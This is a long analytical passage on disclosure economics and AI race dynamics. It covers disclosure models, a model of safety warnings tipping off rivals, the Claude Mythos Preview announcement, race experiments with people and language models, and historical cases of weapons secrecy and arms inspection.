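Economists call this process *unravelling*. It can happen even under a monopoly, since the monopolist's customers can reason the same way. But customers must assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, an attitude that Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Experiments can test whether real people are this suspicious. If unravelling worked for AI, a government could treat a missing test result as a bad one, and a law against lying would make a duty to disclose unnecessary.

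### Why developers can still stay silent

Disclosure usually costs something. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed disclosure cost in 1983, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains how this stops the unravelling partway. If proving a rating costs 0.6, a developer rated 3 still proves it and keeps 2.4. A developer rated 2 would keep only 1.4, which is less than the 1.5 that customers pay a silent developer, so it stays silent, as do developers rated 1. The higher the cost, the better the news must be before anyone reveals it, as Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*. The cost might be staff time, or a commercial secret that the evidence would expose.

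Outsiders may also doubt that a developer has any evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would be of no use to a competitor. One answer is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. If half of all developers never tested their models, a silent developer might have a bad result or none. Customers would then expect a rating of 1.75 from silent developers, so a developer that knows its rating is 1 would benefit from staying silent. If nine in ten had tested, customers would expect only 1.25. A developer with a bad result therefore has less to gain from silence when outsiders know that it ran the test, even if they don't know the result.

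Milgrom acknowledged this weakness. His result assumes that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is much harder than verifying a test score. He also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data, and found that the seller would present the most favourable pieces. If a regulator could study only ten of a developer's hundred test results, the developer would present the ten most favourable. The regulator could allow for this, but would still not learn what the other ninety showed.

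The models above all have a single audience, whose good opinion the sender wants. But a company that publishes good news to attract investors may also attract competitors. Smith describes models in which a company reveals everything if a new competitor would probably enter the market anyway, but may stay silent if the competitor's decision depends on the news. In some outcomes of another model, by Alfred Wagenhofer, companies reveal only moderately good news, because the best news would provoke a damaging response.

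### The Claude Mythos Preview announcement

A warning about a dangerous AI model has opposed audiences like these. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair flaws before others had similar models.

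Outsiders could not check most of this at the time. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so they withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document that doesn't reveal the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the document. When Anthropic later releases a report, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Grossman's sellers do something similar when they guarantee the weight of a diamond that the buyer can weigh after the sale.

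A hash does not show that a flaw is serious, but there was other evidence of the danger. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports from its own tests that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group, compared scores on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing programs that exploit known flaws.

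A competitor could also learn from the announcement that Anthropic had made commercially valuable progress. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not trained the model specifically to break into software, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A competitor could therefore infer the progress from the danger alone, but had little need to, because Anthropic also published direct comparisons. Its previous best model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

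OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security professionals access to its models for defensive work, but the programme had existed since February. Ding cautions that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, or distinguish what a rival inferred from the warning from what it read in the published scores. OpenAI did report starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but those rumours didn't come from a safety warning.

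### Ding's model of a warning that a rival also hears

To isolate what a rival can infer, Ding's model leaves out direct reports of capability. It works as follows:

- A developer tests its model and may find verifiable evidence of a danger. It also knows privately whether it is *advanced*, meaning that it has reached a milestone that gives it a valuable lead, though one a rival could still close. Among developers with a dangerous finding, a share *q* are advanced.
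- A developer with such a finding can publish a warning or stay silent. Preparing a warning costs *k*, which can be anything from 0 to *C* with equal probability, and only the developer knows its own cost.
- After a warning, defenders take precautions, for example by repairing software. This is worth *b* to the developer. The benefit *b* includes the developer's own protection from an accident and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.
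- The rival sees whether there was a warning and either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. Speeding up costs an advanced developer *K*<sub>H</sub> and a less advanced one *K*<sub>L</sub>, which is smaller because it has less of a lead to lose.

A warning gives the rival reasons both to slow down and to speed up. It confirms a danger that makes rushing riskier for the rival too, but it is also a sign that the sender may have made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. These effects balance when the rival believes the sender is advanced with probability *u*, and the rival speeds up if its estimate is higher than that.

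If the rival speeds up after a share *x* of warnings, a developer warns only when its cost of warning, *k*, is below *b* − *Kx*, where *b* is the benefit of warning and *K* is the loss if the rival speeds up. An advanced developer has a lead to protect, so its loss, *K*<sub>H</sub>, is larger and it stays silent more often than a less advanced developer with the same evidence and costs.

#### A worked example

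Let *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K*<sub>H</sub> = 2, *K*<sub>L</sub> = 1, *C* = 5 and *b* = 1. The table gives the share of dangerous findings that each kind of developer would report if it expected the rival to speed up after a given share of warnings.

| Rival speeds up after | Advanced developers report | Less advanced developers report | Warnings that come from advanced developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
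| 0% of warnings | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 25% | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 36% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 40% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

If the rival never sped up in response to warnings, 60% of them would come from advanced developers. Speeding up is worthwhile when that share is more than 40%, so the rival would do better to react. But if it sped up after half of all warnings, advanced developers would stop sending them, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. The only stable rate in between is speeding up after 36% of warnings. At that rate, exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced developers, and the rival gains equally from speeding up and from keeping to its plan.

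Ding's general formula, for cases where *q* is above *u*, is *x* = *b*/*b*†, where

*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*).

Here *b*† = 2 + 0.16/0.2 = 2.8, and 1/2.8 is about 36%. Once *b* reaches 2.8, the rival speeds up after every warning, but it never does if *q* is no higher than *u*.

The model doesn't depend on companies deciding at random whether to speed up, which they don't do in practice. Ding also considers rivals that differ in how much speeding up would cost them, so that only some find it worthwhile, and advanced developers still report less often than other developers.

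At *b* = 1, another possible outcome is that no developer ever warns, because each expects its rival to take any warning as a sign that the sender is advanced and to speed up. Ding argues that this outcome is unstable. Less advanced developers would gain from warning under a wider range of rival reactions than more advanced ones would, so a sensible rival should attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced developer and not speed up.

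### What happens when warnings earn a larger reward

Suppose a government subsidises warnings and raises *b* from 1 to 2.

| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings that advanced developers report | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Findings that less advanced developers report | 12.9% | 25.7% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 36% | 71% |
| All dangerous findings that end with the rival speeding up | 3.1% | 12.2% |
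| Rival's belief that a sender is advanced | 40% | 40% |

Warnings double, and the rival responds to each one twice as often, so pursuit quadruples. The rival's belief stays at 40% because any increase would lead the rival to speed up more, and advanced developers would then stay silent again until the belief fell back.

Officials could easily misread the results of such a subsidy. They would see twice as many valid warnings from the same mix of developers as before, and might conclude that the subsidy had no effect on the race. They would notice the change only by watching the rival's spending and research schedule. With rivals of different kinds, the belief rises a little, but by less than the extra reports from advanced developers would otherwise raise it.

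#### When a subsidy makes an accident less likely

Ding gives his own numerical example, in which a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival speeding up raises it by 4. A warning therefore lowers the risk on average as long as the rival speeds up after fewer than 75% of warnings. The developer in the example would also lose enough in an accident that the defenders' precautions are worth 0.75 to it without any subsidy.

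With those values in the worked example, voluntary warnings without a subsidy prevent about 12 accidents for every 10,000 dangerous findings. The best subsidy, 0.3, raises *b* to 1.05 and prevents between 13 and 14. At *b* = 2, warnings prevent about 2 accidents, and above *b* = 2.1 they cause more accidents than they prevent.

Without a subsidy, warnings can't raise the overall risk in this model. The developer spends resources preparing the warning and may lose some of its lead, and its only benefit is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It therefore warns only if doing so lowers the risk even after counting the rival's response. This result doesn't hold if the developer wants the publicity, as Altman's remark implied about Anthropic, or if the warning protects the developer's own customers while the faster race endangers other people.

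A developer that would lose little in an accident warns too rarely because it ignores the harm to everyone else. This is the argument for a subsidy. In Ding's model, a subsidy reduces accidents only if the developer's own loss from an accident is below *b*†/(2*d*), where *d* is the risk added by the rival's haste. In the example, the limit is 2.8/0.08 = 35 and the developer's loss is 25, so a small subsidy helps. A government would struggle to set the subsidy correctly because nobody has measured these quantities for a real company.

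### Telling defenders without telling the rival

A developer could instead report its finding confidentially to the people who can act on it. If confidential reporting were the only channel, never leaked and protected people as well as public warnings do, both kinds of developer would report 20% of their findings at *b* = 1 and the rival would never react. With the numbers above, this would prevent 60 accidents per 10,000 findings, compared with 13 for public warnings. A confidential channel may reach fewer defenders, but here it would still be safer unless that cut the protection from each report from 3 points to below about 1.2.

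Developers can often choose between a confidential report and a public warning. Suppose a confidential report gives 2 points of protection and is worth 0.75 to the developer, while a public warning still gives 3 points and is worth 1. Among developers that report, about half of the advanced ones now do so confidentially, and all of the less advanced ones do so publicly. The rival speeds up after only 12.5% of public warnings. Across both channels, advanced developers report 15% of their findings and less advanced developers report 17.5%. These reports prevent about 38 accidents per 10,000 findings.

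Public warnings keep their value as a sign of progress even when advanced developers can report confidentially instead. If the rival stopped reacting to public warnings, advanced developers would have no reason to accept the weaker protection of a confidential report, and would go back to warning publicly. The share of public warnings that come from advanced developers therefore stays at 40%, and only the rival's reaction changes. Rewarding both channels equally also avoids the main danger of subsidies, because it gives advanced developers no extra reason to choose the public channel.

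Keeping a report from rivals may be impossible when a rival is also a defender. Google trains frontier models, but it also makes a widely used browser and was one of Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could hardly help Google repair its software without giving it some idea of what the new model could do. A bigger group of defenders also makes leaks more likely, whereas in Ding's model the rival cannot observe the confidential channel at all.

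### Voluntary and mandatory reports

A rival learns more about a developer's progress from a compulsory warning than from a voluntary one. If the law made developers publish every dangerous finding, less advanced developers would no longer be overrepresented among those who warn. In the example, the rival would put the chance that a sender was advanced at 60% instead of 40%, and would speed up after every warning. Each warning would lower the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points through the protection it gives, but raise it by 4 because the rival speeds up, for a net increase of 100 accidents per 10,000 findings. A duty to report every finding confidentially would prevent 300 accidents per 10,000 findings, if it gave the same protection and nothing leaked.

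The size of this contrast depends on the assumption that a rival's haste adds more risk than the defenders' precautions remove. If those precautions cut the risk by 5 points, compulsory publication would prevent 100 accidents, more than voluntary warnings would, because so few developers send them. The model therefore supports compulsory reporting to someone who can act, but whether it supports immediate publication depends on how much defenders can do with the news and how strongly rivals respond to it. Like the race models, it leaves out voters and legislators, who might respond to a public warning by restraining both companies.

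Ding notes that compulsory reporting may also change which tests developers run. A developer that must report every danger it finds has a reason not to look very hard, and it can then truthfully say that it has nothing to report. This brings back Dye's problem, so a duty to report works better alongside a duty to run specified tests.

The model's main prediction, that advanced developers withhold more, is hard to check from published warnings because the test depends on knowing which warnings were withheld. Ding suggests comparing voluntary warnings with confidential, mandatory records of evaluations held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator. To measure pursuit, researchers would also need to know what the rival had planned before the warning, and to distinguish a faster push for new capabilities from wider access for defenders, such as OpenAI's expansion of access in April.

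## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

Outsiders can't count the warnings an AI developer decides not to send. In a laboratory experiment, researchers assign each player's private information, so they can see what the player withholds. This lets them test some of the assumptions behind the models of disclosure and racing, although the stakes are small and the players don't run AI companies.

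### Whether people treat silence as bad news

In theory, a sender with verifiable evidence reveals all of it, because receivers assume the worst about anything missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver who must act on whatever the sender discloses. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld the unfavourable, so they revealed less than the theory predicts.

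The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they thought receivers would react, and on average they predicted those reactions correctly. Receivers also acted on their own beliefs, but many of them weren't suspicious enough of missing information, as senders who withheld bad news had expected.

In the earlier example of safety ratings from 1 to 3, a developer with a 1 gained nothing by hiding it, because customers assumed the worst. If customers instead assume that a silent developer has a 1.6, the developer with a 1 gains 0.6 by staying silent, while a developer with a 2 still prefers to prove its rating. If they assumed anything above 2, the developer with a 2 would also have a reason to stay silent.

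Receivers trusted silent senders too much when they had no repeated feedback. People who keep finding out what silent senders were hiding can become more suspicious, but the public rarely learns what an AI developer left out of a report. A regulator that sees several developers' unpublished test results can learn more easily. The receivers' excessive trust weakens the argument that a ban on lying would make a duty to disclose unnecessary, at least where the audience is ordinary customers or voters.

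The result may not apply to investors and rival companies, who have more practice at interpreting silence. The game also leaves out the possibility, raised by Dye, that a silent developer has nothing to show, which would give receivers another reason to be lenient.

### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival technology companies. The rules were:

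- In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward one and a half.
- Unsafe also pays more in the round itself. Two Safe players earn 1 each and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After that, each round has a 20% chance of being the last.
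- Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100, and players who tie share it.
- A winner, or a player who ties, may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, a player can expect to earn:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
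| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if both are careful, but each can win outright by cheating once. At the 10% risk, they do slightly better if both are reckless than if both are careful. The game therefore has some of the tension of the race models. It differs greatly from them in that a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, while a disaster in those models hurts everyone in the race.

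The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They had preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, after players did not behave as the original model predicted. According to the regressions and test statistics, people in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

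The researchers found other patterns in exploratory analysis, after their planned tests had failed. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so next were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. Players may have been imitating their rivals or defending themselves, but some of the effect may just reflect differences between pairs. In the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

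The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. In rounds after both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. The effect was barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect had the opposite sign. Basing policy on this result would be a mistake before a preregistered study has replicated it.

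#### What the players could see

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, every player saw the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race. The groups differed only in the maximum risk, so the experiment can't show whether a race becomes safer when rivals learn more about each other.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players could see almost everything but had no way to agree on playing Safe. They chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The paper suggests transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe conduct, though its players already had a great deal of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, visibility helps only if the firms also expect each other to hold back.

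A follow-up experiment could randomly assign pairs to see each other's choices immediately, three rounds late or never, and let half the pairs in each group make an agreement first. If agreements broke down more often when players saw each other's choices late, that would support Fudenberg and Koh's claim that a long lag makes secret racing more attractive. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, monitoring and commitment among the extensions that future experiments should test.

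### Language models in the same race

If language models played like people, researchers could test disclosure rules on thousands of simulated companies at little cost. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the two-player race, recorded 60 players' worth of choices from each, and compared these with the choices of 340 of the human players.

In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human one, but their sequences of moves differed. The researchers grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's into two.

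Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People did not switch so sharply. Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, does predict a sharp switch. At its main settings, players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to add so much random behaviour that success hardly affected which strategies spread.

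Pham and colleagues tested most of the models with six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A single sentence in the instructions can therefore largely determine how reckless the models are in a simulated race.

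It's also unclear how well the models understood the game, since returning a valid move doesn't show that a model is following the race. In a comprehension check of 685 test answers, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected winnings correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this check, and larger models may well do better.

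Pham and colleagues varied the wording, the executive's personality and whether a model got help with arithmetic about its own payoffs. None of this changed what the models knew about their rivals, so the study provides as little evidence about secrecy as the human experiment does. They also ran races with three to five companies, but adding a company also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these races don't isolate the effect of competition.

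Similar problems arise in simulated military crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. A government that used such simulations to predict how a rival would react to a disclosure could be badly misled.

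### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games allow many more than two choices. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, two teams play the governments of the United States and China and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team invents and takes up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort among projects. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The teams are heading towards AI known in the game as radically transformative, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

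*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects three facilitators' impressions of 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Although the report is now dated, and its companies include Baidu and Tencent but not OpenAI or Anthropic, several of the recurring events it describes concern who knew what.

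Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. It often happened in secret, and teams that had neglected security found out late that they had lost their lead. Often one alliance was ahead in AI research and the other in hacking, so a single successful theft could reverse their positions. Kokotajlo expected secret AI projects to leak to rivals in much the same way.

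Secrecy also undermined agreements. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research effort cheated. Cheating was harder if the teams had worked on verification, but players rarely prioritized auditing the companies, even though companies often talked about safety in public while cutting corners in private.

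In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned from published research or spying that its rival was close to finishing, and attacked to stop it. Tan expects a similar danger from monitoring late in a race. However, the facilitators found that building up military forces was sometimes less destabilising than building up hacking capability. They suggest this may be because everyone can see an army grow, but add that players also seemed to regard hacking as a smaller breach of the rules.

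In these games, good outcomes nearly always required coordination between teams that had reasons to compete. Teams had the best chance when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and then made treaties with strict verification. Pausing before the most advanced systems often led to a better ending. But no team ever delayed the final deployment because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms should agree on pacing before safety has fallen far behind.

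#### What role-play can suggest and what it cannot measure

One of the facilitators' main conclusions is that states and the public will keep struggling with the effects of the previous generation of AI while companies build the next. But they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The games can show what might follow from that assumption and how players cope with it, but not whether it is true.

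The evidence for the other patterns is also informal. The three facilitators helped create the game, ran the sessions, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the report. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most of their findings as happening "often" or "usually", without a count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also note that the players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, so few Chinese people helped decide what "China" did. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

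Players may also cheat more because they know when the game will end. A team that breaks a treaty in the closing minutes never has to negotiate with the others again, as a real government would. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by ending their races at a random point.

A game like this is most useful for finding sequences of events that a planner might have missed, such as a stolen model turning a comfortable lead into a close race overnight. It can't show how likely such a theft is or how much an inspection system would reduce cheating. To estimate the effect of inspections, facilitators could randomly choose which sessions allow secret actions and have someone who doesn't know the assignment compare the results. This would still only measure how players behave, but it would separate the effect of secrecy from the facilitators' expectations.

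The public has almost no role in the game. A die roll, adjusted for factors such as unemployment and unrest, decides each American election, and AI became the deciding issue in only a few games, near the end. The designers tried adding other teams in early versions, but those without their own AI research, or authority over companies that had it, found little to do and rarely affected the outcome. That may be realistic, but it means the game can't show what citizens would do if they learned what the companies knew.

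### What people say and what they do

The experiments give some guidance on which questions to ask in surveys of what citizens know and want. Before the race, Fernández Domingos and Han had each player choose one of six gambles, from safe to risky, with real money at stake. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found almost no correlation between this choice and how often a player later chose Unsafe (r = −0.015). In Jin, Luca and Martin's game, by contrast, players' stated beliefs about each other were strongly related to what they did.

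The two studies measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask in general terms how worried people are about AI or how much risk they would accept. Researchers may learn more by asking about a particular situation, such as what respondents would conclude if a company published its model's scores in coding and mathematics but nothing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If most people concluded nothing, companies could leave out bad results with little harm to their reputation.

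The players in two of these games also cannot represent the voters of a country that has to decide how much developers must disclose. Of the race players whose choices Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland. All five conference sessions of Intelligence Rising took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk.

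The evidence from the games that information changes people's minds is again impressionistic. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought that playing made large changes in belief possible, and made players more willing to discuss drastic effects of AI that they might otherwise have dismissed as speculation. They did not measure these changes, which could also have come from spending hours acting out a story in which AI advanced quickly. A survey experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could tell a random half of a representative sample what a company's unreleased model can do, tell the other half nothing, and ask both who should be allowed to decide on its use. The difference between their answers would estimate how much the public's views depend on facts that only the developer now has.

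## What secret weapons programmes and arms inspections show

Governments that built weapons in secret, or tried to find out whether a rival was doing so, risked war, whereas players in a laboratory race experiment risk only a small payment. Historians can also now read much of what officials believed at the time. But there are only a few such cases, and none involves a private company selling its product to the public, so each needs some adjustment before it applies to AI.

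### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt authorised the American atomic bomb project in March 1942 and asked for "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read Roosevelt's note as an order to hide even the project's existence, which made it a deep secret. His book *Restricted Data* traces American nuclear secrecy from that project to the end of the Cold War. An RJISSF roundtable on the book quotes him describing secrecy as a set of ideas, activities and organisations that leave "some people knowing things, and other people not".

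The project's leaders hid it from Congress because Congress had the authority to intervene and could stop the work by cutting the money or forcing a public debate. Germany probably couldn't have stopped the Americans from building a bomb even if it had learned of the project. Keeping legislators ignorant for this reason is close to what Dahl later objected to in nuclear policy.

In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican congressman, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, about rumours of a secret project. Scientists had supposedly persuaded the president to back "breaking down the atom", and a barrel of the result would keep Berlin burning for a year. Engel threatened to oppose the Manhattan Project's budget and make the rumours public unless Stimson told him what the project was. Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave in. Several others had tried to audit the project, including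 Harry Truman when he was a senator. Stimson had briefed a few congressmen in 1944, but most of their colleagues voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

The Soviet Union was much better informed. According to the US Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, Soviet intelligence services heard of British and American talk of a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its bomb-building organisation. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Soviet spies learned of the project before the FBI did. The secrecy itself also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, who noticed that British and American articles on fission had suddenly become scarce and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. Later, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on weapon designs from the Los Alamos laboratory. The Department of Energy estimates that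 spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project three years before Truman did, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. When President Truman hinted to him about a powerful new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman boasted in a note that Stalin hadn't understood the hint. American officials also overestimated how much secrecy had gained them. The historian Houghton describes a consensus that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

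Foreign rivals do not always find out about a secret weapons programme. Germany and Japan had atomic programmes too, but they picked up only rumours. The Soviet Union succeeded because it spent heavily on spying and because some of the project's staff sympathised with communism. Most of its sources were volunteers, and Fuchs, Hall and a third spy at Los Alamos did not know about one another. Leaks of this kind depend on the workforce's loyalties and on how much a rival is willing to spend.

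An AI company is probably easier to spy on than Los Alamos was. The army could draft a suspected physicist to post him away from sensitive work, whereas an AI researcher can resign and take the main ideas to a competitor. AI companies are also less able to hide their work from legislators. It is public knowledge that they exist and roughly what they are trying to build, so the Manhattan Project is a closer parallel to a single unreleased model or an undisclosed training run than to a whole company.

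### Racing a programme that had stalled

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) thinks Compton's fear was genuine but notes that it also supported his case for a faster American programme. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed, so they kept to small-scale research.

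The Allies learned this gradually:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of industrial work.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat this as final while any real possibility remained.
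- In February 1944 Stimson told congressmen that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.
- Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

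Work on the American bomb continued throughout. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos. He later said his purpose there ended once it was clear there was no race. The scientists may have misunderstood what the weapon was for. Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target had always been Japan, but Rotblat told Makhijani that scientists never had any idea of using it there.

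Groves set a standard of proof that intelligence could hardly meet, because failing to find a German bomb project didn't prove that there wasn't one. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

Whether such evidence should change a decision depends on the payoffs. People who want their country to race for AGI often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with numbers: each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. On those numbers, proof that the rival had stopped would be no reason to slow down, because 4 is more than 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe,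 even for the winner. They think a country might have good reason to race only if its rival were certain to, so good information about the rival could prevent a race. Rotblat reasoned about the German threat in this way.

The parallel with China is loose. Germany had no serious bomb effort by 1944, while Chinese companies release strong AI models that anyone can test. But foreigners cannot easily see how far the companies' unreleased work has gone or how much the Chinese government wants to build AGI quickly. American officials who assume the worst about both, as Groves did about Germany, will find little evidence that could change their minds.

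### Soviet germ weapons under a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and within about two years set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared civilian but hid a large expansion of the country's weapons work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

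In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Much clearer evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

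Even after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated on an enormous scale, the United States didn't push for inspections. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, the American government gave up a chance to strengthen monitoring in the 1990s mainly to protect its own work on defences against germ weapons.

This case resembles AI because the equipment and skills for making a germ weapon are much the same as those for making vaccines, just as the computers that serve customers can also train a more dangerous model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. AI should be easier to monitor in that a frontier training run needs a huge data centre, while a germ laboratory can be small. But if outsiders had to wait for a defector, as they did with Biopreparat,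 they might wait 15 years, which is longer than large language models have existed.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

When two rivals both build up their forces, they often end up poorer and no stronger relative to each other, so a limit could benefit both. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the reason such limits are rare, because a state can always let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections are often the problem, because an inspector looking for banned weapons may also learn where a base is weak and how to attack it.

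In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher still detects it with probability τ. A deal is worth *S* more to the two states together than having no deal, and the watcher can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the first state would gain from the new weapon. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, a deal can deter cheating when

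(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose. The cheat loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes obvious, or if the attempt fails and the watcher notices. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain.

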